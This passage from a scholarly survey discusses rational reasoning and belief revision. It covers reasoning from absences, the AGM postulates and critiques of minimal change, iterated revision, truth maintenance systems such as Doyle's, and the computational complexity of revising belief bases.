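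- She reasons only as far as the intention to take a boat or a train, and something else settles which. This may happen automatically, as when a left-handed shopper picks the bottle on the left. If she settles it by further reasoning, the original problem returns.
- She reasons partly from the absence of any intention about how to travel. Once she intends to take the boat, she can no longer reason in this way.
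- She reasons to the boat from her original three attitudes, and could still reason to the train. But she remembers the boat when she starts to, and the new conclusion no longer seems right.
- She notices by introspection that she has not chosen yet, and uses this belief as a premise. Her choice makes the belief false.

Dietrich and Staras represent all four with a single kind of rule. It adds one attitude from a set K, but only if the agent has all the premises and nothing from K. That last condition prevents her from forming a second intention. But they prove that reasoning with these rules never removes an attitude, so their solution helps a traveller who has not chosen yet, but not one who already intends to take both.

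Any theory of rationality in the 2019 model can be written entirely as demands of the form "if you have all of P, you have at least one of U", where P and U are sets and one of them may be empty. If U is empty, the demand is a consistency requirement, and Theorem 2 applies. If U has one member, it is a closedness requirement, and Theorem 1 applies. If U has several, Theorem 4 applies.

### How an attitude might disappear

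The negative theorems depend on the assumption that people cannot reason from absences or towards them. Dietrich and colleagues say the difficulty disappears if people can.

Lifting the bar on reasoning from absences would help the traveller who has not compared Athens with Rome. She could first draw every conclusion that her existing preferences support, including a preference for Athens over Rome, and only then form preferences between places she still hasn't compared. A new preference formed this way could not make her preferences circular, because that would require an existing chain of preferences running the other way, and she would already have used that chain to compare the two places.

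Whether to lift the bar depends partly on what we call reasoning. Harman counts giving up a belief as reasoning, and most people would say that the twin reasoned throughout. Dietrich and colleagues accept that readers who use the word more broadly can read their results as being about explicit reasoning. But it's still a substantive question whether giving up an attitude is something a person does or something that happens to her.

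They suggest three ways in which reasoning could lead to the loss of an attitude without concluding in it:

- Reasoning might remove the grounds for an attitude, which then disappears by itself. For example, someone might come to believe that she ought not to have it.
- Some attitudes might fade unless something renews them, and a conflicting attitude might prevent this. A belief that it is raining may not survive a new belief that the sun is out.
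- An attitude that someone forms consciously might crowd out a conflicting one that she has never consciously formed.

The twin fits the last description well, since his belief about Sunday opening was habitual and his belief in the notice was explicit. But all three routes end in an automatic process, so neither brother consciously controlled the loss of his old belief. The difference is that the twin's reasoning set off the process and determined which belief he lost.

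The statistician Leonard Savage described a similar change of his own. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage later represented the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
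| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

He preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. Once he saw the gambles as lotteries with numbered tickets, he noticed that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference to either choice. If one of the first eleven tickets came up, he would rather have the $500,000. He concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all.

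Dietrich and colleagues point out that this reasoning gave Savage a new preference for Gamble 3 without removing his old preference for Gamble 4. To explain how he lost the old preference, they turn to what he wrote about finding that his preferences were circular. When he compared them, he found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". They assume that something similar happened with the gambles, and that he merely observed the old preference disappear.

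This is one man's introspection about a theory he had invented, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Savage also admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices, and his reasoning does not explain why the new preference prevailed over the old one. His conclusion is no more secure than its premises, one of which was a gut preference for a guaranteed $500,000.

### "Ought implies can"

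Many philosophers accept that if you ought to do something, you must be able to do it. Fink assumed this about rationality when he argued against process requirements. Combined with Theorem 2, the principle seems to have the absurd consequence that if nobody can reason their way out of a contradiction, rationality does not forbid anyone to believe one.

The argument needs "can" to mean "can by reasoning". According to Botting's *A Defence of Broome's First-Order Model of Practical Reasoning*, Kolodny argued in 2005 that for any requirement of rationality there must be a process of reasoning through which you can satisfy it. Broome rejects Kolodny's arguments and leaves open whether reasoning can satisfy every requirement. He expects automatic processes to keep most people from having contradictory beliefs. If he is right, people can be consistent, as they can keep their balance, without having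 to reason about it.

This blocks the absurd consequence, but it is little help to someone who wants advice. If a man's automatic processes fail and leave him with two contradictory beliefs, he cannot use reasoning alone to follow the instruction to drop one. He may have to use indirect means. Broome's examples are a hypnotist, a programme of self-persuasion and, in science fiction, a pill. A man who stubbornly expects the pharmacy to be open on Sundays could also walk past it every Sunday until he stops expecting it.

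It is also unclear whether the principle applies to rationality. Broome believes that people have reason to do what rationality requires, but admits he cannot prove it. If the requirements only describe a mind in good order, they can be correct even if nobody can meet them.

Completeness requirements are easier to give up than consistency requirements. If nothing in a person's beliefs and preferences leads her to a view about x and y, it seems odd for rationality to require her to have one without specifying which. The philosopher Daniel Hausman does not think it requires this. Dietrich and colleagues note that economists who agreed with him would have to rethink how they interpret inconsistent choices. Economists often conclude that someone who picks x in one setting and y in another has made an error, but she may have no preference between the two. Even so, a theory of rationality could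 hardly drop all completeness requirements, since an ass that starves because it cannot choose between two bales of hay has surely made a mistake.

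## What does minimal change require of a believer, and what does it leave open?

AGM theory includes an operation for removing a belief, which Broome's kind of reasoning lacks. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson came to the subject by studying changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors by studying conditional sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, last revised July 2026), the model they published in 1985 and its descendants still form the core of the field. Belief revision theorists usually introduce the model with the norm of minimal change, but they disagree about whether its postulates express that norm.

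### Expansion, contraction and revision

The believer starts with a belief set K. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows logically from a set of sentences X. The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, K + A, adds a sentence A and removes nothing. The result is Cn(K ∪ {A}), which contains every sentence in the language if A contradicts K.
- Contraction, K ÷ A, removes A and adds nothing. The believer also has to give up enough other beliefs for A not to follow from the rest.
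- Revision, K * A, adds A and removes whatever stands in the way of consistency.

Isaac Levi proposed that to revise by A, a believer first gives up not-A (contraction) and then adds A (expansion), so K * A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A. William Harper's identity defines contraction in terms of revision, with K ÷ A = K ∩ (K * ¬A). Contracting by A leaves the old beliefs she would still hold if she learned that A was false.

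These are the AGM postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * A = Cn(K * A) | She believes everything that follows from her new beliefs |
| Success | A ∈ K * A | She believes the news |
| Inclusion | K * A ⊆ K + A | She believes nothing beyond what her old beliefs and the news jointly entail |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K * A = K + A | If the news is compatible with her old beliefs, she keeps them all and adds it |
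| Consistency | If A is consistent, so is K * A | Only contradictory news can make her beliefs contradictory |
| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K * A = K * B | The wording of the news makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K * (A ∧ B) ⊆ (K * A) + B | Learning A and B together gives her no belief that she would not get by revising by A and then adding B |
| Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K * A, then (K * A) + B ⊆ K * (A ∧ B) | If B is compatible with her beliefs after learning A, learning both together gives her every belief she would get by revising by A and then adding B |

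The first six are the basic postulates, and Vacuity includes the condition that Lin calls Preservation. The last two connect a believer's response to one piece of news with their response to another.

The basic postulates require much less of a believer when the news contradicts what she already believes. Vacuity does not apply, and Inclusion holds trivially because K + A contains every sentence. She must believe the news, stay consistent and accept what follows from her beliefs, but the postulates do not otherwise require her to keep any particular old belief.

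### The parcel again

The woman waiting for her parcel believes that it went out on Monday (p) and that it will arrive by Thursday (q). If we ignore every other subject and count logically equivalent sentences as one, her belief set has eight members: "p and q", p, q, "p if and only if q", "p or q", "if p then q", "if q then p", and the tautology.

On Thursday she learns not-q, so she must first contract by q. A remainder is a largest possible part of K that does not entail q, so adding back anything else from K would bring q back. The sentences "p or q" and "if p then q" jointly entail q, since the conditional delivers q if p is true and the disjunction delivers it if p is false. No remainder can contain both, which leaves two remainders:

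- the consequences of p, which are p, "p or q", "if q then p" and the tautology
- the consequences of "p if and only if q", which are that sentence, "if p then q", "if q then p" and the tautology.

In partial meet contraction, a selection function picks out the best remainders and she keeps what they share. She then adds not-q.

| Remainders selected | What she now believes | Old beliefs lost | New beliefs gained |
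|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences of p | p and not-q | 4 | 4 |
| Consequences of "p if and only if q" | not-p and not-q | 4 | 4 |
| Both | not-q, with no view about p | 6 | 2 |

These are the same three options that logic left open when the parcel first failed to arrive.

Gärdenfors and Makinson later described the choice through epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how much the believer would resist giving them up. By their definition, a belief B survives contraction by A if "A or B" is more entrenched than A. So p survives the loss of q if "p or q" is more entrenched than q, and "if p then q" survives if it is more entrenched than q. In their ordering, a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched half, and q is equivalent to the conjunction of "p or q" and "if p then q". She therefore keeps p if "p or q" is more entrenched than the conditional. If the conditional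 is more entrenched, she keeps that and concludes that the parcel did not leave on Monday. If they are equally entrenched, she loses both p and the conditional.

In Adam Grove's 1988 version, the believer ranks possible situations by how close they are to what she now believes. When she gets the news, she believes whatever is true in all the closest situations that fit it. She keeps p, the belief that it left on Monday, if "it left on Monday and is late" is closer than "it did not leave on Monday and is not here".

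By the representation theorem for revision, an operation satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when some selection function generates it. It satisfies all eight exactly when the selection follows a transitive preference among remainders. Entrenchment orderings and Grove's rankings generate this same class of operations. Each of the woman's three outcomes satisfies all eight postulates under a suitable ordering.

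### Where the ordering comes from

The theorem shows that every revision policy that meets the postulates fits some ordering. It does not show whether the believer had that ordering in mind, how she acquired it or how she used it. Similarly, an economist can construct a preference ordering that fits a shopper's purchases without learning why she buys what she does.

Gärdenfors suggested that beliefs with more explanatory power and informational value should be more entrenched, so a believer should usually give up a single factual statement before a law of nature. This advice is useful in cases about swans and birdcages, but it does not help the woman much, since neither of her beliefs is a law of nature.

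Another possible source is credence. Sven Ove Hansson (2023) uses probabilities that can differ from 1 by an infinitely small amount, and treats a sentence as fully believed if its probability is 1 or that close to it. When the news is consistent, the changes in full belief that these probabilities produce are exactly the AGM revisions. But the believer would then need very finely graded credences, and the result does not show how she could get them.

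The believer would also have trouble consulting the ordering, because remainders, like belief sets, are usually infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as "cognitively inaccessible". Hansson's descriptor revision (2017) avoids remainders by having the believer choose directly among the belief sets she might end up with.

### Is the change minimal?

Taken literally, minimal change should mean selecting a single remainder every time, because that loses the fewest old beliefs. Suppose the woman's language covers more than parcels, and she has no opinion about whether it is raining in Lima. Since she believes q, she also believes "q or it is raining in Lima" and "q or it is not raining in Lima". Together these entail q, so she has to give up one of them, but giving up both would lose more than necessary. Once she learns not-q, the one she kept commits her to a view about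 whether it is raining in Lima. Alchourrón and Makinson proved in 1982 that this happens with every sentence, so a contradicted believer who loses as little as possible ends up with an opinion about everything.

Selecting all the remainders has the opposite effect. The woman then keeps only not-q and its consequences, so she loses even her belief about her own name because a parcel is missing. This also satisfies the AGM postulates. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed further postulates to protect beliefs on subjects unrelated to the news. These are compatible with the original eight but add a norm of relevance that the eight do not contain.

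In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that minimal change was never the principle behind AGM theory, although he and many colleagues had often repeated that it was. His first argument is that, when the news contradicts the old beliefs, no acceptable revision makes only some of the changes that another makes. Suppose two consistent revisions by A both contradict K, and one includes a belief B that the other lacks. The revision with B keeps an old belief, "not-A or B", that the other loses, but it also adds a new belief, "A and B", that the other avoids. The woman faces the same trade-off, since she gives up more old beliefs but adds fewer new ones if she suspends judgment about p.

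Rott argues that if the postulates do not protect old beliefs from new information that contradicts them, a representation theorem about those postulates cannot add the protection. The theorem does supply a ranking of situations, and a minimal change can naturally be read as a move to the closest ones. But this reading is optional, because the mathematics would work equally well if the "close" situations were called distant.

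He also rejects the rule that a believer should give up her least entrenched beliefs. His counterexample can be adapted to the parcel by changing the letters. Suppose the woman thinks that if she is wrong about anything, the parcel probably left on some other day but will still be here by Thursday. Her next guess is that it left on Monday and is late, and her last is that it neither left on Monday nor will be here by Thursday. This makes p less entrenched than "if p then q". But when Thursday passes without the parcel, her best remaining guess is that it left on Monday and is late, so she keeps p and gives up the more entrenched conditional. This is sensible, because the news has ruled out the possibility that made her doubt p. So the fact that she trusts the post more than the sender does not settle which belief she should drop.

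Counting only true beliefs does not help either. Suppose q was false and the woman now correctly believes not-q. For any truth r that she still does not believe, she used to believe "q or r", which is true, and she has now lost that belief. Rott concludes that anyone who corrects a false belief also loses some true ones, unless she comes to know every truth at once.

His target is the usual description of AGM theory, and he takes no position on whether people ought to be conservative about their beliefs. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, starts from the other end and asks which postulates follow from minimal change itself. He counts a revision as minimal if no alternative that includes the news would make fewer additions without more retractions, or fewer retractions without more additions. This is the economist's notion of Pareto-optimality,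 and he proves that it comes to three conditions:

- The believer accepts the news.
- Her old beliefs and the news together entail all her new beliefs.
- If she already believed the news, she changes nothing.

These requirements are weaker than the AGM postulates. Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, illustrates the difference with a cognitive scientist who believes only that if the program SOAR is not intelligent, no machine is. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. Vacuity, an AGM postulate, requires her to conclude that no machine is intelligent. Pareto-optimality also allows her to give up the conditional and stay undecided about other machines, because she loses an old belief but avoids adding a new one.

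Ranking retractions as worse than additions restores Vacuity. But if the believer applies that ranking when the news contradicts her, she ends up with either a contradiction or an opinion about everything. Schulte therefore describes the relevant AGM postulates as a mixture of the two approaches. He also points out that Consistency has a purpose other than minimal change. Someone with contradictory beliefs already believes the news, since a contradiction entails everything. The smallest change would be to do nothing, but AGM theory requires her to repair her beliefs.

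For belief bases, additions and retractions no longer conflict, because only changes to the stored sentences count. A consistent revision is then Pareto-optimal exactly when the believer removes no more stored sentences than consistency with the new information requires, and then adds that information. The AGM postulates allow larger losses. Minimal change therefore demands less than AGM theory when every consequence of a person's beliefs counts as a belief, but it limits losses more strictly when only stored sentences count.

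### The recovery postulate

AGM theory also has postulates for contraction, and one of them, Recovery, directly limits which beliefs a believer can lose: K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A. If she gives up A and then simply adds it back, all her old beliefs must return. This seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again.

Recovery seems wrong in the case of someone who has read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, she again believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, though her only evidence for this was the novel.

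Partial meet contraction on belief sets has this effect because it preserves certain conditionals. Before the discovery, the believer accepted "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" simply because she believed Cleopatra had a son. Keeping that conditional cannot restore the belief that Cleopatra had a child, so every remainder contains it. When the believer later accepts that Cleopatra had a child, the conditional implies that Cleopatra had a son, so she believes that again too.

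Recovery is hard to avoid. The postulate of core-retainment, which requires only that every lost belief contributed in some way to A, looks weaker, but on belief sets it implies Recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's severe withdrawal avoids Recovery but creates strange links between unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then giving up at least one of these beliefs would make her give up the other too. As of July 2026, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction on belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

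Belief bases avoid this problem. If the reader stores "son" and "daughter" and nothing else about Cleopatra, contraction by "she had a child" removes both, and later learning that she had a child restores neither. Someone who cares only about revision can also ignore the problem, because in a revision by A, Recovery preserves sentences of the form "if not-A then B", which A entails anyway.

### What the postulates assume about the believer

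Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision: A Critique* (2001) that nobody can tell whether a postulate is reasonable without a description of the agent and its situation. The description should cover what the agent's state contains, what the agent can observe, and whether it knows its observations to be true or only believes them.

The Success postulate requires a believer to accept the new information when she revises her beliefs. Suppose a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She will probably not give up her theory after one trial. Gärdenfors can reply that his theory of belief revision covers only information the believer has already come to accept. This saves Success, but the theory then doesn't cover the decision whether to accept it, which was the difficult part for the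 scientist.

The critique does not show that the postulates are false. Friedman and Halpern describe an agent whose sensors are reliable, so it knows whatever it observes. This agent satisfies all the postulates, provided they are restated for a richer kind of state and contradictory news is set aside. But it can never observe A and later not-A, because A and not-A cannot both be true of an unchanging world. Other theorists have dropped Success and let the believer refuse some news. In Makinson's screened revision (1997), for example, the believer rejects anything that conflicts with certain core beliefs, which are immune to revision. The scientist could keep her theory this way, though someone still has to say which beliefs belong in the core.

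In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies reject the method of postulates altogether. They hold that revision depends on the arguments behind a person's beliefs, so a belief set and a new piece of information are not enough to determine the revised belief set. They conclude that the AGM operators are ill-defined and that, on the best interpretation they can give the postulates, virtually all of the postulates are false.

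On their own theory, arguments start from perception and use reasons that further information can defeat. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. If an object looks red to someone, she has a reason to believe it is red. If she then learns that it stands under red lights, which can make things that aren't red look red, she loses that reason without gaining evidence that the object is another colour.

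The news about the lights is a problem for Vacuity. If she had no view about the lighting, the news is compatible with all her beliefs, and Vacuity requires her to keep believing that the object is red. A defender of AGM theory could say that she had tacitly assumed normal lighting, so the news contradicted that assumption. This reply works here, but it works in every case only if she already had a belief ruling out each circumstance that might undercut one of her reasons.

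Defenders of AGM theory have a better answer to the charge that its operators are ill-defined. Two people can have the same belief set but different selection functions, each of which can reflect the arguments that person relies on. Each person then has a well-defined revision operation. But Pollock and Gillies could fairly point out that the arguments now determine how each person revises, and that the selection function only records the result.

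Their alternative also needs additional rules. If Brown calls Smith unreliable and Smith calls Brown unreliable, each report undercuts the other, so neither can be assessed first. They say that Pollock's program OSCAR reaches a definite verdict in every case, but the verdict is only as good as the theory of reasons built into the program.

### Changing one's mind more than once

An AGM revision starts with a belief set and an ordering but produces only a belief set. If the believer then learns something that contradicts her new beliefs, she needs an ordering to revise them, and the postulates do not require it to be related to the old one. But if B is compatible with what she believes after learning A, the postulates do require that learning A and then B have the same result as learning both at once.

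Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997), proposed four more postulates for someone who learns A and then B:

- If B entails A, she ends up with the beliefs she would have had from learning B alone.
- If B contradicts A, she also ends up with the beliefs she would have had from learning B alone.
- If she would have believed A after learning B alone, she believes A now.
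- If she would not have rejected A after learning B alone, she does not reject A now.

In Grove's terms, learning A may move the situations where A is true relative to those where A is false, but it should not change the order within either group.

Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed that the postulate about contradicting news is inconsistent with AGM theory if revision depends only on a belief set. For example, one host believes only that if a guest comes, she will drive, and another believes only that if she comes, she will not drive. Both hear that she is not coming. In the logician's sense of "if", her not coming entails both conditionals, so the hosts now have the same belief set. Then both hear that she is coming after all. According to the postulate, the first host should now believe that she will drive and the second that she won't. But an operation that depends only on belief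 sets must give both hosts the same result.

The solution is to revise a richer state that includes the ranking. Darwiche and Pearl do this with a method from Wolfgang Spohn that gives each situation a number, with 0 for the least surprising. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true. When someone learns an A that she did not already believe, the ranks change as follows:

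- where A is true, new rank = old rank − rank of A
- where A is false, new rank = old rank − rank of not-A + 1.

Craig Boutilier (1996) instead made the smallest possible change to the ranking. He moved only the closest situations that fit the news to the front and left the rest in order. Darwiche and Pearl tested this on someone who sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, notices that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is not a bird. If she starts with no opinions, the ranks before and after the expert speaks are:

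| Situation | Darwiche and Pearl: before | After | Boutilier: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird of another colour | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, not a bird | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another colour, not a bird | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Darwiche and Pearl's method lets her keep her belief that the animal is red, while Boutilier's leaves her with no view about its colour, even though the expert said nothing about colour.

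Rott gives an example in which such conservative revision errs in the other direction. Someone believes that Barney is French or Flemish, learns that he is not French, then learns that he is not Flemish, and concludes that he is French. In both examples the believer accepts recent news but ranks it so low that she gives it up first when more news arrives. Minimal change in the ranking is therefore a poor way to save the principle of minimal change in belief.

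Boutilier's method satisfies all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. Darwiche and Pearl's own method goes beyond the postulates, and Friedman and Halpern ask why a believer should always hold new information with the lowest degree of firmness. How firmly she holds it affects which beliefs she gives up later. Suppose she believes p with firmness 1 and q with firmness 2. If she learns that they are not both true, she gives up p. But if a completely reliable observation had first confirmed p, she would give up q. The observation changes how firmly she believes p but not what she believes, so an account that tracks only her belief set would leave out its effect.

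Theorists have since proposed many other ways of shifting a ranking, and the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says opinions about them still "differ widely". Hansson showed in 2012 that, with a slightly altered definition, a single selection function can work for every belief set, so a believer can revise repeatedly without extra postulates. But his construction is so general that it places no new constraints on how her second change of mind should relate to her first.

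## How does a machine carry out a belief revision?

In 1979, six years before the AGM postulates appeared, the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program that revises beliefs. His truth maintenance system works alongside a second program, the problem solver, which draws inferences. The truth maintenance system records each conclusion with the reason for it. When a new reason arrives, the system recomputes which of the recorded conclusions to believe.

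### Nodes and justifications

Doyle described his method informally. *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) restates it with exact definitions. Each sentence the program might believe is a node, labeled *in* if the program believes it and *out* if it does not. An *out* label does not mean that the program believes the sentence is false, since the sentence's negation would be a separate node.

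A justification has the form ⟨I | O → c⟩, where I is the in-list, O is the out-list and c is the conclusion. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and c is a premise.

Suppose a traveller's program has four nodes:

- T: the timetable lists the flight under Orly
- D: the timetable is out of date
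- F: the flight leaves from Orly
- R: the traveller should take the train to Orly

The program has three justifications: ⟨ | → T⟩, ⟨T | D → F⟩ and ⟨F | → R⟩. The second means that the program believes the flight leaves from Orly (F) because the timetable lists it there (T) and nothing indicates that the timetable is out of date (D). D has no justification, so it is out, and the other three nodes are in.

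An acceptable labelling must be closed and founded. It is closed if the conclusion of every valid justification is labelled in (believed). It is founded if the believed nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. The order T, F, R meets this condition. If F rested only on R and R only on F, no such order would exist, so the program would have to label both out.

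Now the airline announces that a new timetable took effect yesterday. The problem solver adds the announcement as a premise, A, and adds the justification ⟨A | → D⟩. The system then takes these steps:

1. It finds that D is out but now has a valid justification.
2. It follows its records forward from D to every node whose label depends on D, directly or indirectly. These are F and R.
3. It sets D, F and R to "unknown" and leaves T and A alone.
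4. It assigns the labels that the remaining ones settle. D goes in because A is in. F goes out because its only justification requires D to be out, and R goes out with it.

If some nodes were still unknown after this, the program would choose labels for them and undo any choices that clashed. Here no unknown nodes remain, so the program has finished, with no belief about where the flight leaves from. If F had had a second justification, such as a call from the airport, F would have stayed in.

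This revision violates Vacuity, the AGM postulate that requires keeping all old beliefs when the new information is compatible with them. Before the announcement, the program's beliefs included neither D nor its negation, yet adding D removed F. The observer who learned about the red lights had the same problem, but Doyle's system needs no tacit belief that the timetable is current, because it can rely on the absence of a reason to doubt it.

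### Tracing a contradiction back to an assumption

Suppose the airline has announced nothing, but the traveller's ticket names Charles de Gaulle airport. The problem solver adds a node C, "the flight leaves from Charles de Gaulle", with the ticket as its premise. The system treats nodes only as labels, so it cannot detect that C conflicts with F. The problem solver therefore adds a contradiction node with the justification ⟨F, C | → contradiction⟩.

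Once the contradiction node goes in, the system traces its support backwards. C rests on a premise, but F rests partly on D being out, which makes F an assumption. The system can therefore remove F by giving D a justification, which it draws from the conflict. D then goes in, and F and the contradiction go out. Programmers call this procedure dependency-directed backtracking. An older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice first, so a program using it might have begun by cancelling the traveller's hotel.

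After the repair, the program believes that the timetable is out of date, although its only evidence is the conflict. That inference is sensible here, but Beck points out that the added justifications can produce labellings that the original ones do not support. If C had also rested on an assumption, such as that the ticket contained no misprint, the program would have had to choose between giving up F and giving up C. Almeida and Casals note that early systems made such choices on largely heuristic principles. Doyle's program had a procedure for finding beliefs it could give up, but no systematic preference among them.

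Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system postpones the choice between conflicting assumptions. *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986) treats a truth maintenance system as a cache that saves the problem solver from repeating inferences or running into the same contradiction twice. The system stores with each node the sets of assumptions that support it. F holds if the timetable is current and C holds if the ticket is correct, and the system records that these two assumptions cannot both be true. The traveller can then see what follows from either assumption without relabelling, though she still has to choose one before she buys a train ticket.

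### Circular justifications

Circular justifications that pass through out-lists cause more trouble than simple circular support. If the program believes F unless it believes C, and C unless it believes F, there are two acceptable labellings, and the one it reaches may depend on which node it examines first.

In *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (1989), Doyle later treated this as a problem of choice. One set of stored beliefs can yield several incompatible sets of conclusions, and logic does not determine which to use. He proposed that the agent use the set with the highest expected utility. He required it only to behave as if it had chosen the best set, not to construct and compare them all.

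Some loops have no acceptable labelling. Suppose the timetable has a printed line saying that it is out of date. Let V be "the timetable is reliable" and D be "the timetable is out of date", with the justifications ⟨ | D → V⟩ and ⟨V | → D⟩. If V is in, D must be in too, and V loses its only support. If V is out, D has no support and must be out, so V has a valid justification and must be in.

Beck works through a network with this structure. The algorithm tries to label the nodes, finds the clash, resets both to unknown and repeats this forever. In a simpler loop, where a node's only justification is its own absence, the algorithm stops but wrongly labels the node "in", which makes that justification invalid. Both loops contain an odd number of steps through an out-list.

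The algorithm can also fail when a correct answer exists. Beck gives a network of seven justifications with one acceptable labelling. The program finds that labelling if it examines the nodes in one order but cycles forever if it examines them in another. His remedy is to randomize the order so that the program eventually tries one that works.

A better search procedure would avoid these failures but could still take a long time. Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that deciding whether a network has any acceptable labelling is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems needs exponential time in the worst case. This is true even when the program already has an acceptable labelling and adds just one justification.

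### Belief bases

A belief base is a simpler record, containing sentences without the reasons for them. The woman with the missing parcel and her neighbour had different bases for the same belief set, and one of them faced a choice that the other did not.

Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction explains how this happens. To give up q, a program first finds every q-kernel, which is a smallest possible group of stored sentences that entails q. It then removes at least one sentence from each kernel. The function that picks these sentences is called an incision function. A third woman, who stored a single sentence about the parcel, gets a third result:

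| Stored sentences | Kernels for q | Beliefs after learning not-q |
|---|---|---|
| p; if p then q | {p, if p then q} | Either p and not-q, or not-p and not-q |
| p; q | {q} | p and not-q |
| "p and q", as one sentence | {"p and q"} | Not-q, with no view about p |

These are the same outcomes that AGM theory allowed under different selection functions. In a belief base, the way the agent stores her beliefs therefore partly determines which ones she keeps, as a selection function does in AGM theory.

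Whether losing p is acceptable depends on why she stored p and q together. Gärdenfors reports that the main argument for bases is that some beliefs have no standing of their own and are only inferred from others. If the third woman got "p and q" from one informant, who turned out to be wrong about q, she has some reason to doubt p as well. But if a programmer typed the two facts on one line to save space, losing p along with q is arbitrary.

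### Should an agent store its reasons?

Truth maintenance systems implement the foundations theory, in which an agent drops a belief that has lost its justification. AGM theory belongs with the coherence theory, in which the origin of a belief does not matter. Gärdenfors defended the coherence theory in 1990, partly because people seldom keep track of their reasons. He had in mind experiments like one in which psychologists told people how well they had distinguished real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores were invented. The participants' opinions of their own ability still reflected the scores.

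This is good evidence of how people revise their beliefs, but it only weakly supports conclusions about how they rationally should. Someone who has forgotten why she believes something may be right to keep believing it. The participants, though, had learned only minutes earlier that their evidence was worthless, and most people would call it a mistake to keep relying on it.

Gärdenfors also argued that storing every reason is computationally demanding and largely unnecessary. A belief set with an entrenchment ordering already contains much of the same information, because the ordering determines which other beliefs the agent would lose by giving up a particular one. He thought such a belief set could also provide many of the computational advantages of belief bases.

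Doyle replied in 1992 that Gärdenfors had exaggerated the difference between the theories. A truth maintenance system can hold a belief as a premise, without a reason for it, and it relabels only the nodes that a change affects. Doyle thought that storing reasons was the most direct way to implement the coherence theory on a computer. He also argued that if an ordering contains enough information to recover the agent's reasons, updating it takes at least as much computation as updating the reasons.

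Someone who accepts a crude ordering that leaves out reasons can set aside the argument about resources. But to stop believing that the flight leaves from Orly when she learns that the timetable is out of date, the traveller needs a finer ordering, in which the closest situations with an outdated timetable include some where the flight leaves from elsewhere. The justification ⟨T | D → F⟩ recorded this information in one line.

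### How hard is revision?

A program would have trouble even storing what AGM theory assumes. Nebel (1996) points out in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* that even if we make belief sets finite by counting equivalent sentences as one, the preference information is usually exponential or doubly exponential in the size of the base. Five independent facts give 32 possible situations and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sentences that differ in meaning. Thirty facts give more than a billion situations to rank.

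Belief bases avoid the storage problem, but the program still has to compute with them. Researchers usually study whether a sentence q follows from a given base after the program revises that base with some news. To answer this, the program has to test whether sets of sentences are consistent, which is the satisfiability problem of propositional logic. Nebel concludes that revision is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

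The amount of computation needed to revise beliefs depends on the method. Suppose someone's calendar contains 20 pairs of appointments, and she learns that only one appointment in each pair can take place. The largest sets of appointments consistent with this news contain one from each pair, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such sets. Under full meet base revision, she keeps a conclusion only if it follows from the news combined with any one of these sets, no matter which. If she had ranked all 40 appointments by importance, she could instead go down the list and keep each one that was consistent with the news and the appointments already kept, which would take about 40 tests.

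Nebel's survey includes these two methods and several others. The last column below follows from their definitions, for a base of n sentences:

| Method | What the agent keeps | Consistency tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full meet base revision | What follows from every largest part that fits the news | Exponentially many in the worst case, by known methods |
| Prioritised base revision | The same, but using only parts that do best at saving higher-ranked sentences | Exponentially many in the worst case, by known methods |
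| Linear base revision | Each sentence that still fits, from the top of a strict ranking down | About n |
| Lexicographic base revision | As many sentences as possible from the top rank, then from the next | At most about n |
| Cardinality-maximising base revision | What follows from every part that saves the greatest number of sentences | About log₂ n |
| Cut base revision | All sentences ranked above the point where the conflict appears | About log₂ of the number of ranks |

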